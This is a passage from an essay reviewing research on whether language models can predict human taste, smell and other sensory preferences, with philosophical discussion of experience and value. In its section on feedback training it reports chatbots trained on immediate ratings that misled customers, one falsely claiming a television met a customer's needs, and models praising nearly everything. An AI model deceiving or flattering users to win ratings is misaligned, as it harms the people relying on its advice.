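If A's strength is 1.0 and B's is 0.4, A has a 65% chance of being the more similar food. This model scored 61.0% on its own. It learned its feature weights from the panel's ratings of the other foods, so the combined score doesn't measure what a language model can learn from text.

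Chemical information helped less than one might expect. The researchers tried three representations of the molecules in each food, taken from models that could label a single molecule as sweet, bitter, sour or umami with 84% to 90% accuracy. Representations from the more accurate models didn't give better predictions for whole foods. Language models had a similar problem with mixtures of smells.

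### One taster and a hundred

The tasters agreed with one another very little. Two people who tried the same two foods ranked them in the same order only 54.7% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.077. The median taster agreed with the average of the other tasters on 65.0% of pairs. This is consistent with the 54.7% figure, because two people who each independently agree with the panel 65% of the time would agree with each other 54.5% of the time (0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545).

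The average of many such people is far steadier than any one of them. If *r* is the reliability of one person's rating, the reliability of an average over *n* people is

*n* · *r* / (1 + (*n* − 1) · *r*)

With *r* at 0.077 and 100 tasters, this gives about 0.89. Even a panel of that size can't reliably order every pair of foods, because some are nearly tied. The researchers split the panel in half and found that the halves agreed on the order of about 82.5% of pairs. They treat this as the approximate ceiling for any model.

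A score is therefore best compared with a range from 65.0%, the median taster's score, to 82.5%. On the pairs that the tasters had rated, the combined model scored 66.1%, with a margin of error of more than five points, so it did about as well as one person. Gemini alone scored 65.4%, but on all 935 pairs, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. When the researchers reran the same prompt for a later check, Gemini scored 63.9%, a bigger change than the gap between its first score and the median taster's.

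Matching one taster is an easier test than it sounds, even though the tasters had eaten the food and Gemini had not, because the tasters were reporting their own experience, not guessing what others would say. Someone trying to predict the panel's responses might do much better, but Thomas and colleagues have not yet tested this with professional food scientists.

The later check tested whether Gemini had recognised particular products and remembered their reputations. Gemini identified a specific product in its written reasoning for 12.5% of pairs, although the prompts contained no brand names. It wasn't reliably more accurate on those pairs. Telling it to reason only from composition and appearance changed the score from 63.9% to 63.4%. These results make simple recall an unlikely explanation for its score, though a model's written reasoning doesn't always show what it relied on.

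Results also varied widely by category. Gemini got 87.5% of coffee creamers right and 46.7% of ice creams. Large categories count for more in the overall score, and weighting all 24 categories equally lowered the combined model's score from 68.3% to 64.1%.

How much an imperfect model is worth to a food company depends on these differences. Suppose the company invents many recipes and tastes only the ones that the model ranks highest. If predicted and actual ratings follow bell curves, the expected improvement over choosing recipes at random is

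ρ · (σ / μ) · φ(*t*) / (1 − Φ(*t*))

Here ρ is the correlation between prediction and rating, σ/μ is how much the recipes vary relative to their average, and the last factor depends only on what fraction of recipes the company picks (about 2.06 for the top 5%). For burgers, the combined model's correlation was 0.81 and the variation was 0.19, which gives an improvement of 32%. For chicken nuggets, the correlation was −0.275 and the variation was 0.155, so choosing by the model would give results about 9% worse than choosing at random. Neither figure is reliable, because each category had only ten products, but a company can't know in advance whether the model will help or hurt in its category.

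### Similarity is not the same as liking

TasteBench measures how closely a food resembles an animal product, not how much people enjoy it. The two usually go together, but not always. Van den Bedem and colleagues found that in all 14 meat categories, tasters gave the best plant-based product a significantly lower similarity rating than the real meat. But for unbreaded chicken fillets, they liked the best plant-based product almost as much as the chicken, rating it only 0.1 points lower on a seven-point scale.

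*What Can Large Language Models Do for Sustainable Food?* (Thomas, Yee and colleagues, 2025), the earlier study on which TasteBench builds, did test predictions of liking, and the language models performed badly. Six models were given the ingredients and nutrition facts of 41 plant-based products, without photographs. They were tested on 495 pairs of products that tasters had rated clearly differently on overall satisfaction, purchase intent, meatiness, greasiness, juiciness, sweetness or saltiness. OpenAI's o1-preview did best, with 64% correct, but a set of simple rules, such as that the product with more fat will be greasier, got 67%.

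On overall satisfaction, a rule that added up fat and salt got 73% right, compared with 64% for o1-preview and about 40% for three of the other models, which is worse than guessing. The models beat the rules on meatiness, where counting protein didn't help. The study left out nearly tied pairs, so its questions should have been easier than TasteBench's. Its models were also much older, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference is progress.

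The models did somewhat better with ordinary recipes. GPT-4o picked the recipe with the higher rating on Food.com 64% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the dish that people ordered more often from an imaginary restaurant's menu 73% of the time. In the restaurant test, people chose by reading, as the model did. The Food.com ratings presumably come from people who had cooked the food, but the site's 1.4 million reviews are public, and the models' training data may include some of them.

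### How much of liking people share

Whether anyone could predict what people like from a description depends partly on how much people like the same things. Arshamian, Gerkin and colleagues (2022), in *The perception of odor pleasantness is shared across cultures*, tested this for smells with 225 people from nine non-Western communities, including the Maniq, the Semaq Beri, the Semelai, and city dwellers in Mexico and Thailand. Each person smelled ten pens, each holding a single type of molecule, and ranked them from most to least pleasant.

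The researchers then divided the variation in the rankings into three parts. Suppose an odour's average position is 3 across everyone and 4 within one community, and one member of that community ranks it 7th. The middle of the ranking is 5.5, so the gap between 5.5 and 3 is due to the molecule, the gap between 3 and 4 to the culture, and the gap between 4 and 7 to the individual. Each part's share of the total is the sum of its squared gaps over all people and odours, divided by the sum for all three parts.

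The molecule accounted for 41% of the variation, the individual for 54%, and the culture for 6% (the figures add up to 101% because of rounding). The 6% may overstate the effect of culture, since culture still accounted for 2% when the researchers assigned people to cultures at random. The method could have detected a large effect, because culture's share rose to 41% when they scrambled the odours differently for each culture to simulate a world in which culture determines what smells good.

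These shares explain why a model can predict a group's average ranking well but its members' rankings badly. The communities' average rankings correlated with one another at 0.82, but knowing the average ranking perfectly would account for only 41% of the variation among individuals, a correlation of √0.41, or about 0.64. The individual share includes personal taste but also noise that no model can predict, since people may not rank the same ten pens the same way twice.

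Arshamian and colleagues also trained a program to predict pleasantness from chemical structure, using New Yorkers' ratings of 466 other molecules. In every community, its predictions matched people's rankings better than the rankings of a randomly chosen member of the same community did. So ratings from one rich city can predict fairly well, on average, which smells people in a rainforest will like. This is encouraging for predictions by language models, which learn mostly from English. It also fits the finding that Jahai and Dutch speakers made similar faces at the same odours. The pleasantness questions on which language models scored 70% to 75% also concerned averages.

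The Maniq agreed least with one another about which smells they liked, even though their language has fifteen words for smells, so people can evidently share a vocabulary for smells without sharing preferences.

Rankings don't show how much people like the smells overall, so a community that hated all ten could give the same ranking as one that loved them. In *Odour preferences of children and adults across four diverse cultures*, Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues (2026) instead asked 394 people in Tanzania, Papua, Pakistan and Scotland for ratings. The order was again similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.79 between cultures, but the levels differed. Fish came last everywhere, yet on a scale from 0 to 100 the Hadza of Tanzania gave it an average of 48.5 and the Pakistanis 14. Part of this difference may be due to the Hadza using a simpler scale with three answers. People also tended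 to prefer smells they knew, and familiarity explained 13.5% of the variation in ratings.

Pleasantness also seems to vary less from place to place than other aspects of smell. In *Demographic and geographical determinants of human olfactory perception*, 909 people from 16 regions rated odours on 12 scales. Where they lived explained 8% to 10% of the variation in their ratings, and intensity ratings depended on region more than pleasantness ratings did.

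An average can also fail to describe most of the people in a group. Of the 103 people who compared the best plant-based chicken fillet with real chicken, 40% preferred the chicken, 32% preferred the plant-based fillet and 28% liked them equally. A model that predicted a near tie would be right about the group as a whole but wrong about the 72% who had a preference.

### Praise for almost everything

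Some models seem to greatly overestimate how much people will like a food. Torrico (2025), in *The Potential Use of ChatGPT as a Sensory Evaluator of Chocolate Brownies*, made up fifteen brownie recipes and told ChatGPT (version 3.5) to pretend to taste each one. Some recipes were standard, while others replaced the butter with fish oil, the eggs with mealworm, or the sugar with citric acid. ChatGPT gave every brownie between 8.5 and 9.5 out of 10.

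The test has two weaknesses. Torrico had no human tasters, so there is nothing to compare the scores with. Also, ChatGPT based each score on a flattering description of the brownie that it had written itself, under instructions not to mention the ingredients.

People don't necessarily mind insects in baked goods. In *The Crick-Eatery*, a 2022 study, tasters rated brownies made with cricket powder between 6.89 and 7.67 on various qualities, and ordinary brownies between 7.33 and 7.87. In *Effect of the Addition of Yellow Mealworm (Tenebrio molitor)*, oatmeal cookies scored 8.90 without mealworm, 8.20 with 10% and 6.20 with 30%. ChatGPT's 9.0 for a brownie with 10% mealworm may therefore be only a little high. Its 9.5 for a brownie with 20% citric acid is much less plausible, because that is several times the concentration in lemon juice and the standard recipe got the same score.

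*Tastes without distinction* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found the same tendency with music. It used data from 9,249 Americans who had said in a 2012 survey which of 17 kinds of music they liked. The researchers described each person to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 by age, sex, race, education, income and whether they lived in a city, and told the model to answer as that person. Repeating this produced 554,940 simulated respondents.

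On average, real people liked 24% of the kinds of music, while simulated people liked 40% to 46%, depending on the model. Only 19% of real people liked folk music, compared with 82% of the people GPT-4.1 simulated. One possible reason is reporting bias, since people who don't care for folk music rarely say so in writing. Torrico suggests something similar for food, which people mostly describe favourably.

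GPT-4.1 did rank the 17 kinds of music roughly in order of their real popularity. Its percentages differed from the real ones, but the rank correlation between them was about 0.75.

The models did not reproduce how people's tastes go together. Ma and colleagues measured how strongly liking one kind of music was associated with liking another, on a scale from 0 to 1. The association between blues and classic rock was 0.40 among real people and 0.04 among simulated ones. For hip-hop and bluegrass, it was 0.07 and 0.61, respectively. Across all 136 pairs, the real and simulated associations had a correlation of only 0.06. The average association was nearly the same in both groups, so comparing averages alone would not have revealed the problem. This matters for prediction because a person's other tastes are among the best clues to whether they will like something new.

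### Simulated shoppers

The most favourable results come from *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025). The study used 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans had read about a proposed personal care product and rated how likely they were to buy it from 1 to 5. The researchers had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash answer the same surveys in the role of people with matching ages, incomes and other traits.

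When asked for a number, the models nearly always said 3, while most people said 4 or 5, so models don't always overestimate how much people will like things. The researchers then had the models answer in a sentence or two, and compared each answer's embedding with those of five reference statements, one for each point on the scale. Suppose the cosine similarities for points 1 to 5 are 0.50, 0.52, 0.56, 0.60 and 0.58. Subtracting the smallest leaves 0, 0.02, 0.06, 0.10 and 0.08, and dividing by their total gives probabilities of 0%, 8%, 23%, 38% and 31%. These give an average rating of about 3.9.

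This made the spread of ratings much more like the human one. The models also ranked the products well, reaching about 90% of the highest expected correlation, which the researchers estimated by comparing two halves of the human panel, as in TasteBench. If the halves correlated at 0.7, for example, a score of 90% would mean a correlation of 0.63 between the model and people.

Without any personal details, Gemini's simulated shoppers liked nearly everything. The spread of their ratings matched the human spread even better than when those details were included, but the accuracy of their product ranking fell to about 50% of the maximum. A realistic spread of ratings can therefore contain little information about which product people prefer.

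There are good reasons to be cautious about the 90% figure. Maier and colleagues adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit the same 57 surveys, and say it isn't clear how well the statements would work on others. The researchers work for PyMC Labs, a data-science consultancy, and Colgate-Palmolive, which makes personal care products. Both companies stand to gain if simulated shoppers can replace real ones. The researchers also think the method works because people have written so much online about products of this kind.

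The more basic limit is that nobody in the surveys had used the products. Respondents read a description, sometimes with a picture, and imagined buying the product. The model received the same description. This resembles the finding that language models match people's ratings of imagined smells better than their ratings of real ones. The surveys didn't measure whether people would enjoy the taste of the toothpaste.

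### Texture, touch and pain

For *FoodSense*, Ishraq, Aarushi and colleagues (2026) showed 8,382 people photographs of 2,987 dishes and asked how good or bad each would probably taste, smell, feel in the mouth and sound. As in the NECTAR tastings, individual ratings agreed little, but their averages were reliable. For taste, the reliability of one person's rating was 0.17, and the formula for averages gives 0.81 for the average of the 21 or so people who rated each picture.

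The researchers fine-tuned a version of Google's Gemma 3 on some of these ratings and tested it on new pictures. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.37 with people's, compared with 0.21 before the training and 0.25 for the best of the other models. Some of those other models had smaller errors, though, because they rated nearly every dish near the middle of the scale, much as the simulated shoppers did when they answered 3. The study tested how well models can guess what people expect from a photograph of food, not whether the food met those expectations.

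The fine-tuned model did as well on texture as on taste and smell, with a correlation of 0.40. The 2025 study by Thomas and colleagues offers limited evidence on how food feels in the mouth. Given ingredients and nutrition facts, GPT-4o correctly picked the greasier of two products 74% of the time, slightly better than the 69% for a rule based on fat. No model beat that rule on juiciness. These questions are about how strong a sensation is, not whether people like it.

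There seems to be no test of touch comparable to those of food. Researchers could run one cheaply by having people handle swatches of cloth and rate how pleasant each feels, then asking a model to predict the ratings from each fabric's fibre, weave and weight. Some people find wool unbearable and others hardly notice it, so its average rating would describe few of them.

No one seems to have tested whether language models can predict people's preferences about pain, such as whether they would choose a short, sharp pain over a long, dull one. The nearest evidence comes from people who can't feel pain, but they rated how much injuries hurt rather than predicting which of two pains someone would prefer. Researchers could ask patients who have had two painful procedures which was worse, and compare their answers with a model's predictions.

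## Whether understanding a sensory preference requires the sensation

Suppose a model did predict correctly which of two painful procedures patients would rather repeat. A critic could still say that it doesn't understand the preference, because it has never been in pain. The critic's argument has three premises:

1. Much of what people want depends on how things feel.
2. Text doesn't convey how things feel.
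3. To understand a preference, one has to know what it rests on.

If all three are true, a model trained only on text doesn't understand a large share of what people want, however well it predicts their choices.

It is hard to deny that preferences about food, clothes, mattresses and painkillers depend on sensation. *Texture Independently Drives Liking in AI-Generated Alternative Protein Burgers* (2026) reports a blind tasting in which 101 people in a San Francisco restaurant tried five AI-designed burgers and a Big Mac. Texture independently affected how much people liked the burgers. But preferences depend on more than sensation. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, point out that people can have different attitudes to the same experience, so one person may prefer the taste of sugar to salt and another the reverse. People readily say what they like or dislike,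 even when they can't describe the taste.

The second premise is too strong, since text conveys a good deal about how sensations relate to one another. The critic needs only the weaker claim that text leaves out what a sensation is like, and that claim is much harder to dispute. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the third premise and what "understand" means in it.

### Four ways to understand a dislike of wool

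Suppose a woman won't wear wool because it makes her skin prickle. Someone choosing a jumper for her might *predict* that she'll pick the cotton one. They might *explain* the choice by saying that coarse fibres poke the skin and some people are much more sensitive to this than others. They might *weigh* her dislike against other things she wants, knowing how much extra she would pay for cotton or how cold she would have to be before she put the wool on. Or they might *appreciate* the dislike, knowing what the prickle feels like and seeing why she would rather be cold.

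Predicting a sensory preference doesn't require having the sensation. A shop could predict a customer's preferences from a record of what she returned, and the best models already predict a panel's judgments of plant-based foods about as well as a typical taster does. Explaining a preference doesn't require the sensation either. A deaf engineer can explain why people cover their ears when a microphone howls, and knows that they are reacting to how the noise sounds without knowing how it sounds. In that sense, a model can know what a preference is based on.

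Appreciating a preference from the inside seems to require the sensation, or at least one like it, but the sensation isn't enough. The philosopher Bailey (2023) describes someone who used to recoil from an afternoon of birdwatching and now goes eagerly, though their eyes and ears needn't have changed. Bailey attributes such shifts to a change in "sensibility", an emotional orientation that shapes how good or bad things appear. A shop assistant who loves wool has felt plenty of it and may still not see what the woman objects to.

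So the critic is right that appreciating a sensory preference requires the sensation, but wrong that predicting or explaining one does. Whether weighing it against other goods requires the sensation is harder to settle. That question matters most for a model that acts on someone's behalf, because nearly every choice trades one good against another.

### Paul's argument that some experiences can't be valued in advance

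The philosopher L. A. Paul gave the best-known argument that people can't weigh an experience they have never had. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) discusses the decision to have a first child. Under standard decision theory, a person assigns a value and a probability to each possible outcome of each option, multiplies the two, and chooses the option with the highest total. Paul argues that a prospective parent can't supply the values, because they depend largely on what having a child is like for that person, which nobody can know beforehand. Similarly, Mary can't know what red is like while she is in her black-and-white room. She doesn't know whether red will delight or frighten her, and even if she knew it would frighten her, she wouldn't know how much.

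*Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* reduces the argument to two premises. You can know what something is like only if you have done it yourself, and you can judge its value to you, even roughly, only if you know what it is like. If the argument also applied to judging value for other people, a model that has never sensed anything couldn't weigh any sensory preference. The paper objects that knowing what something is like comes in degrees. The first premise is plausible for full knowledge, but partial knowledge may be enough for a rough judgment of value.

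Dougherty and colleagues reject the second premise outright. Most people don't know what torture is like, yet they would rightly refuse to undergo it for a couple of dollars. They describe three ways to estimate the value of an unfamiliar experience:

- **Other people's reports.** If thousands of customers have entered a "Mystery Closet" at a funfair and every one of them greatly valued the experience, it is reasonable to go in without knowing what happens there.
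- **Behaviour.** Anyone can see that a dog racing along a beach with its tail wagging is enjoying itself, though nobody knows what it is like to be a dog.
- **Similar experiences.** Someone who learns that Vegemite is intensely salty and savoury, and who has always hated anchovies and soy sauce, can guess that they won't like it.

A text-only model can draw on more reports of sensory experience than any person can, and it can learn about behaviour from descriptions. It has no experiences of its own to compare with Vegemite, but it doesn't need them to predict a user's reaction if it has been told that the user hates anchovies. It can reason from the user's experience instead.

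Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, shows how to put such evidence into a calculation. He treats the value that an experience will have for him as an unknown fact about the world, and spreads probabilities over the possible answers. Dougherty and colleagues imagine that half of the people who try durian, a strong-smelling fruit, quite like it and half find it slightly nauseating. If liking it is worth 4 and nausea is worth −6, the expected value of a first taste is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, so it is slightly better not to try. (Paul allows that a strong wish for new experiences could tip the balance.)

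Paul's main reply is that a person who decides this way isn't choosing authentically, because the values come from other people rather than from the person's own point of view. Pettigrew answers that he consults other people to find out about himself. If 70% of a large sample valued being a parent highly, he might put his own chance of doing so at 70%, but he would abandon that figure if he learned that the people in the sample differed drastically from him in everything else.

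Authenticity matters less when one person chooses for another. For example, nobody expects a colleague who fetches sandwiches to choose them from everyone else's point of view. Authenticity matters more in a decision such as whether a deaf person should have an operation to gain hearing. In that case, Paul's argument is a good reason for an assistant to inform the decision but leave it to the person.

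### People who have the sensation also misjudge it

Feeling pain is not enough to weigh it properly, since doctors have felt pain and still often rate their patients' pain lower than the patients do. *Differences in acute pain perception between patients and physicians* compared ratings in 77 emergency department cases. Patients rated their pain 7.0 on average, and physicians rated the same pain 6.3. The physician's rating was lower than the patient's in 70% of cases and higher in 17%. Patients rated their pain 8 or more in 48% of cases, and physicians did so in 26%.

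These figures depend on the patient's rating being correct, and two people can use a ten-point scale differently. But the error is uneven. *Medical education and distrust modulate the response of insular-cingulate network*, a brain-imaging study, cites earlier research in which the underestimation began at university, grew with job experience, and mostly affected women and ethnic minorities. One popular explanation is that health workers see so much severe suffering that their idea of extreme pain shifts.

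Having felt pain is not enough to judge its strength in others, and it is not always necessary. People born unable to feel pain misjudged it in others mainly when they had no words or grimaces to go on. Personal experience seems to matter most when other people's reports are unavailable.

People misjudge their own reactions too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes Nomy Arpaly's view that this often happens because people imagine poorly and are too confident in what they imagine. Few people, for example, have considered that coffee would be cold by the time it reached a giraffe's stomach. Overconfidence can also lead people to dismiss good testimony, as when a family doesn't believe a depressed relative's description of the illness. A model that gives proper weight to what people report has some advantage here.

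### Where errors are likely to gather

The argument so far suggests where a model acting for somebody will go wrong most often, though these are predictions, not findings.

Nobody has written about a new stimulus, such as a newly invented protein or fragrance, so a model has to reason from the most similar known stimuli. People do this too. Someone who knows green and red grapes can make a sensible guess about a yellow one. The method fails when a small change in the stimulus makes a large change in the sensation, as with the two mirror-image forms of carvone.

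A person with an unusual body may react quite differently from the people who wrote the text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises a similar example from the philosopher Sarah Moss. In it, 50% of people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who plans to decline one shouldn't put her chance of finding birth miraculous at 50%, and neither should a woman who isn't sure which group she'll be in. In the same way, someone having chemotherapy may find that meat tastes of metal, and an assistant that doesn't know about the treatment will order dinner based on the wrong group's preferences. A prompt can cause the same mistake. For one of their menu experiments, Thomas and colleagues told a model to rate recipes by "standard American omnivore taste preferences", which is reasonable for a menu that hundreds of people will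 use but a poor default for one diner.

Strength of feeling is hard to learn from text because "I don't like wool" can mean anything from mild distaste to being unable to think about anything else. Some wants are also hard to learn because they are too obvious to write down. Guests complain about damp sheets in hotel reviews often enough for a model to know that they want dry ones, but reporting bias probably hides smaller comforts, which people don't mention when they have them or bother to complain about when they're missing.

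### Feedback from people who never taste the dish

Training on human feedback could in principle correct these errors, but whether it does depends on what the people giving the feedback have experienced. In the usual method, a rater picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score each response. The gap between two scores gives the chance that a rater prefers one response to the other, by the same formula that turned the strengths of two foods into a probability. Developers then train the language model to write responses that score highly. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that the available datasets typically contain only the prompt, the two responses and a label for the winner. The method also assumes that each comparison has one fixed probability and treats disagreement between raters as noise.

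Suppose the two responses are recipes for lentil soup. Recipe A is short and adds a spoonful of vinegar at the end. Recipe B is longer, leaves out the vinegar, and describes the soup as silky and deeply comforting. If 70% of readers choose B, the reward model learns to score it higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If 70% of people who *ate* the soups would have chosen A, then A should have scored higher by the same amount, but the mistake would not show up in the data.

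Readers reward style. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) collects evidence that people overestimate how factual assertive answers are and prefer answers that agree with them, and that systems built to imitate human judgments favour longer answers.

Food research often relies on judgments made without tasting. In *Cooking Up Creativity*, Mizrahi, Shani and colleagues (2025) built a system that invents recipes by blending two existing ones, such as a tortilla filled with cheese, broccoli, strawberries and pistachios. It estimated whether ingredients would go together from the share of flavour molecules they have in common, and removed those that clashed. Experts then judged the recipes by reading them. Ishraq and colleagues trained a model on what people expected of food they saw in photographs. People expected to enjoy most of it, and their average rating for taste was 3.89 out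 of 5. A model trained on such ratings learns to predict how good people expect food to be, so if dishes tend to disappoint, its predictions of how good they are will be too high.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots on ratings given right after the conversation, before the customer had found out whether the product was suitable. In simulations, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of customers' choices fell, and one chatbot falsely claimed that televisions had the resolution a customer needed. The same thing happened with chatbots that recommended restaurants. For comparison, the researchers trained other chatbots on ratings given after the rater had seen a simulated outcome.

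They then tested both kinds of shopping chatbot on 200 people:

| Chatbot trained on | Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | Satisfaction after the outcome | Share who regretted buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

Liang and colleagues argue that the method works even if the simulated outcomes contain errors, because the chatbot can't influence those outcomes by making its advice sound better. That removes the incentive to mislead but doesn't supply missing knowledge. A television's resolution can be looked up in a product table, but if a language model has to simulate whether the soup needed vinegar, any gap in what it learned from text goes back into the training data.

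Using real outcomes would avoid this problem. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation straight away, then again when it detects a related event. Eight people used it for two weeks, and 71 of their 182 conversations received a second rating. Trust had changed by the second rating, mostly downwards, which participants put down to things like checking other sources. The result is only just statistically significant, and eight people are too few to generalise from. The timing is also a problem for sensory preferences, because in the paper's example the second question appears when a booking confirmation arrives, which for a restaurant would be before the meal.

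### When to ask instead of guessing

An assistant can avoid some of these errors by asking the person. Suppose it is choosing between two dishes for somebody's dinner and guesses right 66% of the time. A wrong dish costs the diner 10, in whatever units they care about, and answering a question costs them 2. Guessing then costs 0.34 × 10 = 3.4 on average, so asking is better. In general, if the guess is right with probability *p*, a wrong choice costs *L* and a question costs *c*, the assistant should ask when

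(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*

With these costs, it should ask unless it is at least 80% sure.

The 66% is roughly the best score on TasteBench, but it overstates how often the model would match one diner, because it measures agreement with a panel's average. A typical taster agreed with the panel only about 65% of the time. If the model's errors are unrelated to the diner's disagreements with the panel, the model will match the diner when both agree with the panel or both disagree with it, which happens 0.66 × 0.65 + 0.34 × 0.35, or about 55% of the time. The expected loss from guessing is then about 4.5.

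However, the calculation assumes the diner's answer is correct. If the diner is right with probability *q*, the expected loss from asking is 2 + (1 − *q*) × 10, which is less than 3.4 only if *q* is above 0.86. Someone who has eaten both dishes will probably be right more often than that, but a person who has tried neither may not be, for the reasons Paul and Arpaly give. In that case, the assistant would do better to ask whether they like foods they already know, such as anchovies.

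The severity of a mistake matters even more than the accuracy of the guess. If the wrong dish would be a mild disappointment, with a harm of 3, guessing has an expected harm of about 1 and asking isn't worth the interruption. If the texture of one dish would make the person gag, with a harm of 50, the assistant should ask even when it is 95% sure. It therefore has to judge how strongly the person feels, a judgment doctors often get wrong about pain. An assistant that assumes all dislikes are mild will ask too rarely, and the people with the strongest dislikes will suffer most.

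### Panels, sensors and samples

Panels of tasters can provide information that raters who only read recipes can't. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence creates delicious, sustainable, and nutritious burgers* (2026), the AI produced only the ingredients and quantities for the burgers tasted in San Francisco. An executive chef worked out how to prepare and cook each one, and other chefs made them. Someone rating the recipes on paper would have had to imagine that work and any effect it had on the texture.

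But panels are expensive, and they yield averages for the kind of people who took part. Their results are also hard to combine. *Artificial Intelligence and the Generative Science of Food Formulation* (2026) says that sensory data are scattered across companies' private panels and small academic studies that define their terms inconsistently. It calls for open datasets from large groups of consumers, with instrument readings of the same foods alongside the ratings. Ratings for a new food could then be estimated from those of foods with similar readings, even if nobody had written about the new food.

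A sensor alone solves less. A gas sensor may detect that the milk is turning before anyone pours it, but not whether this person minds slightly sour milk in a pancake. An assistant could also watch what people do, as with the dog on the beach, and note which dishes come back half eaten. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that engagement isn't the same as endorsement, and that people can't choose options nobody offers them. A guest may finish the soup to be polite, and an assistant that only orders soup will never learn that the guest prefers salad.

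When neither the assistant nor the person knows how a food will taste, the simplest solution is for the person to try a little, which they can't do with parenthood or surgery. A spoonful of durian ice cream is cheap and gives them the experience that Paul says they were missing. They can then tell the assistant, in words, whether they liked it.
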